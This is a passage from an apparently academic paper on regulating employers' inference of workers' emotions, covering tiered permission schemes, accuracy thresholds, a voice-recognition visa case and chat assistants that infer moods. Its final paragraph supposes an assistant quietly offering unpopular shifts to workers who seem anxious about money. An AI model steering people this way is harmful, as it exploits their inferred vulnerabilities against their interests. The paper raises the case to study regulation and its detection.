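Of the rules that treat all three sources alike, only the relationship ban gives the same result at both levels of accuracy. Horiuchi's scheme would let the call centre keep an accurate anger detector if it met the Tier 3 duties. One of these duties, offering an equivalent route without the software, would help the worker considerably. It is feasible because supervisors can listen to calls themselves. But if her calmest colleagues accept the software, choosing the other route may count against her.

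The result changes if the software predicts who intends to resign. Intention is a core attribute, the worker cannot safely refuse, and the prediction affects her job, so the practice is presumptively prohibited at any level of accuracy. The same may be true if the employer uses a year of flags to conclude that she has a hostile personality. The result therefore depends heavily on the line between a passing reaction and a sensitive trait.

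In Horiuchi's own hiring case, a label of emotional instability looks like a claim about mental health or a sensitive trait, which would make it a core attribute. If an applicant who refused the assessment would lose the job, the scheme's formula would presumptively prohibit the practice rather than place it in Tier 3. Horiuchi does not specify whether the applicant may refuse. Horiuchi can fairly reply that the case was designed to compare data sources, and that stricter employment laws would still apply.

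### Overbreadth and dubious constructs

A rule that covers every data source risks covering almost everything. Horiuchi's trigger partly avoids this by excluding a spelling assistant unless it builds a psychological profile of its user, but it still covers a mood diary that harms nobody. The defence is that the rule imposes only light duties in such cases. Wachter and Mittelstadt avoid the problem by starting with high-risk inferences, but this leads to arguments about what counts as high risk. The relationship ban applies broadly within employment but not outside it, so it does not protect a borrower or a schoolchild unless the legislature adds them.

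Regulation can also make a doubtful idea look respectable. If a regulator approves a "hostility score", employers may conclude that hostility can be measured and that the score measures it. Permission schemes carry the most risk of this because they end in an approval that a vendor can advertise. Mukundan and colleagues can answer that an assessor would, before looking at accuracy, reject a claim with no defensible meaning.

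Because Horiuchi takes the objection seriously, the scheme regulates "attributions" instead of "mental data". Being covered by the scheme does not make a result valid or admissible, and a court or an employer may have to exclude it because nobody has validated it. In Horiuchi's words, the trigger is "not a licence to believe". A busy supervisor might not appreciate the distinction. A ban based on relationship has an advantage here because no official has to certify that the software detects anger.

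### Setting an accuracy threshold

A temporary ban needs an accuracy threshold, and any threshold creates odd results. Suppose the law allows an anger detector if nine in ten of its flags are correct. A detector that catches 85 per cent of angry calls and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others just about passes where workers are angry on 5 per cent of calls. Where they are angry on 1 per cent, it correctly flags 85 out of 10,000 calls and wrongly flags about 50, so only 63 per cent of its flags are correct. The same product would therefore be legal only in call centres where workers are angry often enough. A threshold based on error rates would avoid this, but it would allow the product in places where more than a third of its flags are wrong.

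The parties may not agree on the error rates either. Raji and colleagues describe how a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat English exams for others in Britain. It classed 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the government began cancelling visas without validating the results. Experts later estimated the error rate at between 1 and 30 per cent. A ban on systems with error rates above 10 per cent would have covered this one under some of these estimates but not others. Such disputes would probably be harder to settle for systems that infer mood, because a speaker's mood is much harder to check than her identity.

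Mukundan and colleagues reject any universal threshold, partly because accuracy cannot certify a claim about something hidden. They write the probability of an observation o occurring together with a hidden state z as

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Here p(o) describes everything a tester can observe, such as the recordings and the flags, and q is a theory of how the hidden state relates to those observations. Under one theory, 90 per cent of flagged workers might be angry, while under another, 30 per cent might be angry and the rest in a hurry. Both theories fit the recordings and flags perfectly, because changing q does not change p(o). No number of additional recordings would show which theory is right. The tester needs another kind of evidence, such as confidential self-reports, and a reason to trust it.

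Some inferences can still be useful. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the same action would be justified under each remaining explanation. Offering a flagged worker a break makes sense whether she is angry or rushed, but cutting her pay for anger is not justified under both explanations.

A standard that varies with the use gives assessors a lot of discretion, and employers will look for lenient assessors. Horiuchi admits that the tiers and branch points are a provisional legal design that nobody has tested, but argues that if assessors are too weak to apply them, the jurisdiction should not authorise the riskier practices at all.

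### Models that infer without stating anything

The call centre's chat assistant may soften its replies to an irritated worker without labelling her. Horiuchi's trigger addresses part of this problem because it covers "adaptive states" and lists of numbers as well as labels, and it counts a fleeting output if that output guides an immediate action. But it excludes next-word prediction that carries no mental meaning about a particular person, and a general technical capability is not enough to meet it. A user model in a language model's activations falls between the covered and excluded cases. It may represent the worker as frustrated and change the reply, although nobody set up the assistant to do this or treats its activations as evidence about her.

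If the trigger covers the assistant, it probably covers most chatbots, and then even Tier 1 is hard to comply with. A user should be able to stop the inference without losing an unrelated service, but developers cannot yet remove one such inference without disturbing others. If the trigger does not cover the assistant, the scheme imposes no duties on a system that may hold more information about the worker than the voice software does.

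Proposals that begin with a stated claim do no better, because an assessor cannot check a Validity Case for a claim that nobody makes, and an employer cannot justify in advance an inference it does not know about. Mukundan and colleagues also doubt that average benchmark scores can support guarantees about open-ended conversation, because nobody can predict what users will type. They would still require evidence for the advice that results from the conversation, whatever the model inferred during it.

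Read literally, a ban on all inferences about workers' emotions would forbid any assistant that responds sensibly to an annoyed worker. A ban on employers obtaining or acting on such inferences would let the assistant soften its reply but forbid it from sending her supervisor a note that she "seems frustrated". This narrower ban might not cover an assistant that offers unpopular shifts to workers when they seem anxious about money, since the employer would never see the inference. For cases like this, Horiuchi accepts that a direct rule against the harmful act works better than a rule about data or inferences, if the law can define the act and assign responsibility for it. An inspector could look for such steering by comparing the shifts the assistant offers to anxious and relaxed workers who make the same request.
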